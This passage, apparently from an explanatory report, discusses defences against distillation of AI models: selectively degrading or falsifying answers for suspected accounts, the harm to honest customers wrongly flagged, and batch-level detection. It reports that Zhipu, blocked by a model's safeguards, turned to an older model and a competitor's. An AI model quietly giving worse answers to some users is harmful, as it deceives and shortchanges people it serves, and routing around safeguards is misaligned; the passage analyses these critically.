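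Altering only some accounts' answers resembles Adaptive Misinformation, which gives false answers only to unfamiliar images. A 10% loss of accuracy from antidistillation sampling would matter less if ordinary customers never experienced it, but honest customers whom the company wrongly suspects would still get less accurate answers. A firm that runs large benchmarks or automated research can look much like a distiller, and it would have no way to learn why its answers had become worse.

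Choosing the right accounts is also hard. At Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, each account averaged roughly 860, and resellers mix such traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Javaheri and colleagues expect more from defences that examine large batches of related queries than from any change to single answers, but they believe existing defences of this kind mostly detect a campaign after it has happened. Blocking a subject altogether has worked at least once. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills because of the model's safeguards, then turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model.
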